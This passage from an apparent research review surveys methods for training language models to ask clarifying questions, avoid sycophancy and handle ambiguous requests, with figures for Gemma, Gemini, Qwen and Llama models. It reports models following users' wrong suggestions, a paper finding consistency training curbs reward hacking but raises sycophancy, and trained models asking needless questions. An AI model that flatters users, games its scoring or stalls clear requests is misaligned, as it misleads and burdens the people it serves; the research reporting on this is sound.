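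After training on responses, Google's Gemma 3 27B avoided the user's wrong suggestion 79.5% of the time, up from 67.8%. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 86.0% to 89.2%. Accuracy on the ordinary questions changed by about a percentage point for each model. Using the model's own current responses was important. When the researchers trained Gemini on responses from the much older GPT-3.5, its accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4%, and it followed wrong suggestions more often.

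Consistency training can only preserve good behaviour the model already has. If the model would guess confidently about the unnamed device, the training would teach it to keep guessing. The method also needs a version of the request without the mistake, which is easy to make when the user adds "I like answer A" but impossible when the whole question is about something that doesn't exist. The tests used only wrong suggestions, so they don't show whether the trained models would still accept a useful hint.

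*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports that the consistency training methods it tested reliably reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) but consistently increased sycophancy. It suggests that consistency training strengthens sycophancy because agreeing with the user is a coherent strategy that holds up across different prompts. Irpan and colleagues may have found a conflicting result because they took their target response from a prompt without the user's opinion, which gives the model less reason to be sycophantic.

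### Answering every reading at once

A model can also handle ambiguity without asking. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025) trains a model to list the possible meanings of a request with an answer to each. For example, if a user asks a film database for "horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", the budget could apply to both genres or only to thrillers. The model writes out both readings and a database query for each, and the user picks one.

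The reward depends on whether the request is ambiguous:

ambiguous request: reward = valid answers found / all valid answers

clear request: reward = valid answers found / answers listed

A model that finds both meanings of the film request gets the full reward, even if it adds a third, implausible one. If it lists three answers to a clear question and only one is right, it gets a third of the reward. The training data must include several valid answers to each ambiguous request, but it doesn't need examples of clarifying questions.

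Saparina and Lapata trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to list every valid answer to an ambiguous request. On database requests, it found all of them 3.8% of the time with instructions alone, 58.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 74.1% after reinforcement learning. On questions about a passage, the rates were 45.5%, 20.3% and 61.0%. The model's answers were also more similar to the correct ones than those of a system that asks clarifying questions (83.0 against 75.1). But the two systems used different underlying models, so the result doesn't show that listing answers is generally better than asking.

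The trained model often offered alternatives when none were needed. On clear questions about a passage, only 40.7% of the answers it listed were correct, almost the same as before training. A user can easily skim two short answers, but three sets of repair instructions take much longer to read, and following the wrong set wastes more time. Saparina and Lapata limit their lists to five meanings and suggest that clarifying questions may work better when there are more.

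### Needless questions and wrong final answers

Over-asking is the most obvious drawback of these methods. On a benchmark of tasks for AI agents, the Qwen2.5 model that Zhao and colleagues trained on missing details asked questions on 94.1% of the vague tasks, up from 64.7%. But it answered only 62.5% of the clear tasks directly, down from 100%. The reported rates for clear tasks are all multiples of one eighth, so the test probably contained very few clear tasks. Still, this reward is likely to encourage over-asking, because it gives points for every relevant question and assumes that something is missing.

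The result would be worse in ordinary use if most requests were clear. If 10 in 100 requests lacked necessary information, the model would, at those rates, ask for clarification on roughly 9 of those 10 and 34 of the 90 clear ones. Nearly four in five of its questions would then be needless.

Wang and colleagues' penalty for needless questions seems to help. After SFT and reinforcement learning, their smallest model asked questions on 97.0% of the incomplete problems and 5.9% of the complete ones. At that rate, it would ask about 5 needless questions in the same 100 requests. After SFT alone, a small Llama model asked questions on 30.9% of complete problems, and its accuracy on them fell from 64.1% to 48.6%. Adding reinforcement learning reduced the needless questions to 12.6% and raised accuracy to 75.7%.

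Reinforcement learning also seems to carry over to new material better than SFT. On harder mathematics problems with a missing premise, Qwen3 8B scored 17.3% before training, 26.9% after SFT and 59.6% after reinforcement learning. On an unfamiliar set of database requests, Saparina and Lapata's model found every valid answer 9.1% of the time after SFT and 49.1% after reinforcement learning. But more varied examples can help SFT. In the CLAIM experiments, a model trained on one benchmark's own data correctly decided when to ask 89.8% of the time on that benchmark but 56.0% on CLAMBER. SFT on the broader synthetic data raised the CLAMBER figure to 62.0%.

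Asking doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. In *Clarification Is Not Enough*, Su and Healey (2026) fine-tuned two models on conversations about company accounts, in which a user might ask for net sales without naming the year. Training raised the share of ambiguous turns on which the models asked for clarification from 0.3% to 68% for Llama 3 8B and from 5.3% to 71% for Qwen2.5 7B. But when they asked, only 28% of Llama's final answers and 18% of Qwen's were correct.

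Su and Healey conclude that the main difficulty is using the user's reply. Their measure also reflects badly chosen questions, because it counted any question as the right decision, even one that asked for the wrong information and got only the reply "irrelevant" from the simulated user. The subject was also hard for the models, which got only 38% and 36% of the clear questions right when they answered directly. So b in the earlier formula was low for several reasons, and better judgement about when to ask would fix only some of them.

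### What a successful remedy says about the cause

All three explanations predict that suitable training could make a model ask more questions. On the imitation view, training gives the model new examples to copy. On the scoring view, it awards points for asking. On the assistant-training view, it replaces labels that discouraged questions with better ones. The success of these methods therefore doesn't show how models came to answer confidently when confused.

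Training on a few thousand examples, or with a reward that accounts for what happens after the model asks a question, can change this habit substantially. This supports Hubinger's argument that post-training can override tendencies from pretraining, at least when it targets the behaviour directly.

The wrong incentives can't fully explain why some models fail to ask questions. Even when instructed to ask about missing information, the smallest model that Wang and colleagues tested asked about only 0.7% of the incomplete problems when it reasoned first. It probably failed to detect most of the gaps, or couldn't act on the instruction. The 8-billion-parameter model asked about 57.8% under the same conditions, so a larger model may have much of the necessary ability before any special training.

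The meeting transcripts come closest to testing the imitation view, because they show that the choice of human conversation can affect how well a model asks questions. But the model trained on them had already learned to be an assistant. A more direct test would take the two base models from the ablation, one trained on forum threads with their clarifying questions and one without, and give both the same examples of asking. If removing the questions had left a lasting habit of answering without asking, the model trained without them should need more examples before it asked as often as the other.
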